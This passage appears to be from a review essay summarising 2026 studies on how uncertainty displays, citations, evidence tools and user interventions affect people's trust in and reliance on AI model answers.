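Showing people a model's uncertainty can help them judge its answers, as Steyvers and colleagues found, but it can also mislead them if the model is overconfident. Even honestly reported uncertainty only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed how well models' confidence does this for factual questions, and found typical scores of 0.70 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one of its examples, a model that cut its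 error rate from 25% to 5% by declining questions it was unsure about would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

The evidence on citations is mixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises some experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even when the sources only weakly supported the answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that showing sources increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored the sources on subjective questions. Trust didn't always match the quality of the answer.

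Showing people more detailed evidence may change their attitudes without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence for each claim in a model's answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the tool, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly. A study this small could have missed a modest effect.

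Making people think before they accept an answer can reduce over-reliance, though it takes effort. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance. People can become more suspicious of a model without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

Walsh's article also recommends training employees to recognise persuasive tactics, but mentions no test of such training. The best evidence that people can learn comes from Jones and colleagues' feedback experiments. Users could try something similar by asking a model questions from their own field, where they can check the answers. This would mostly show them how reliable the model is in that field, and someone who found it reliable on physics could still be wrong to trust it on medicine.
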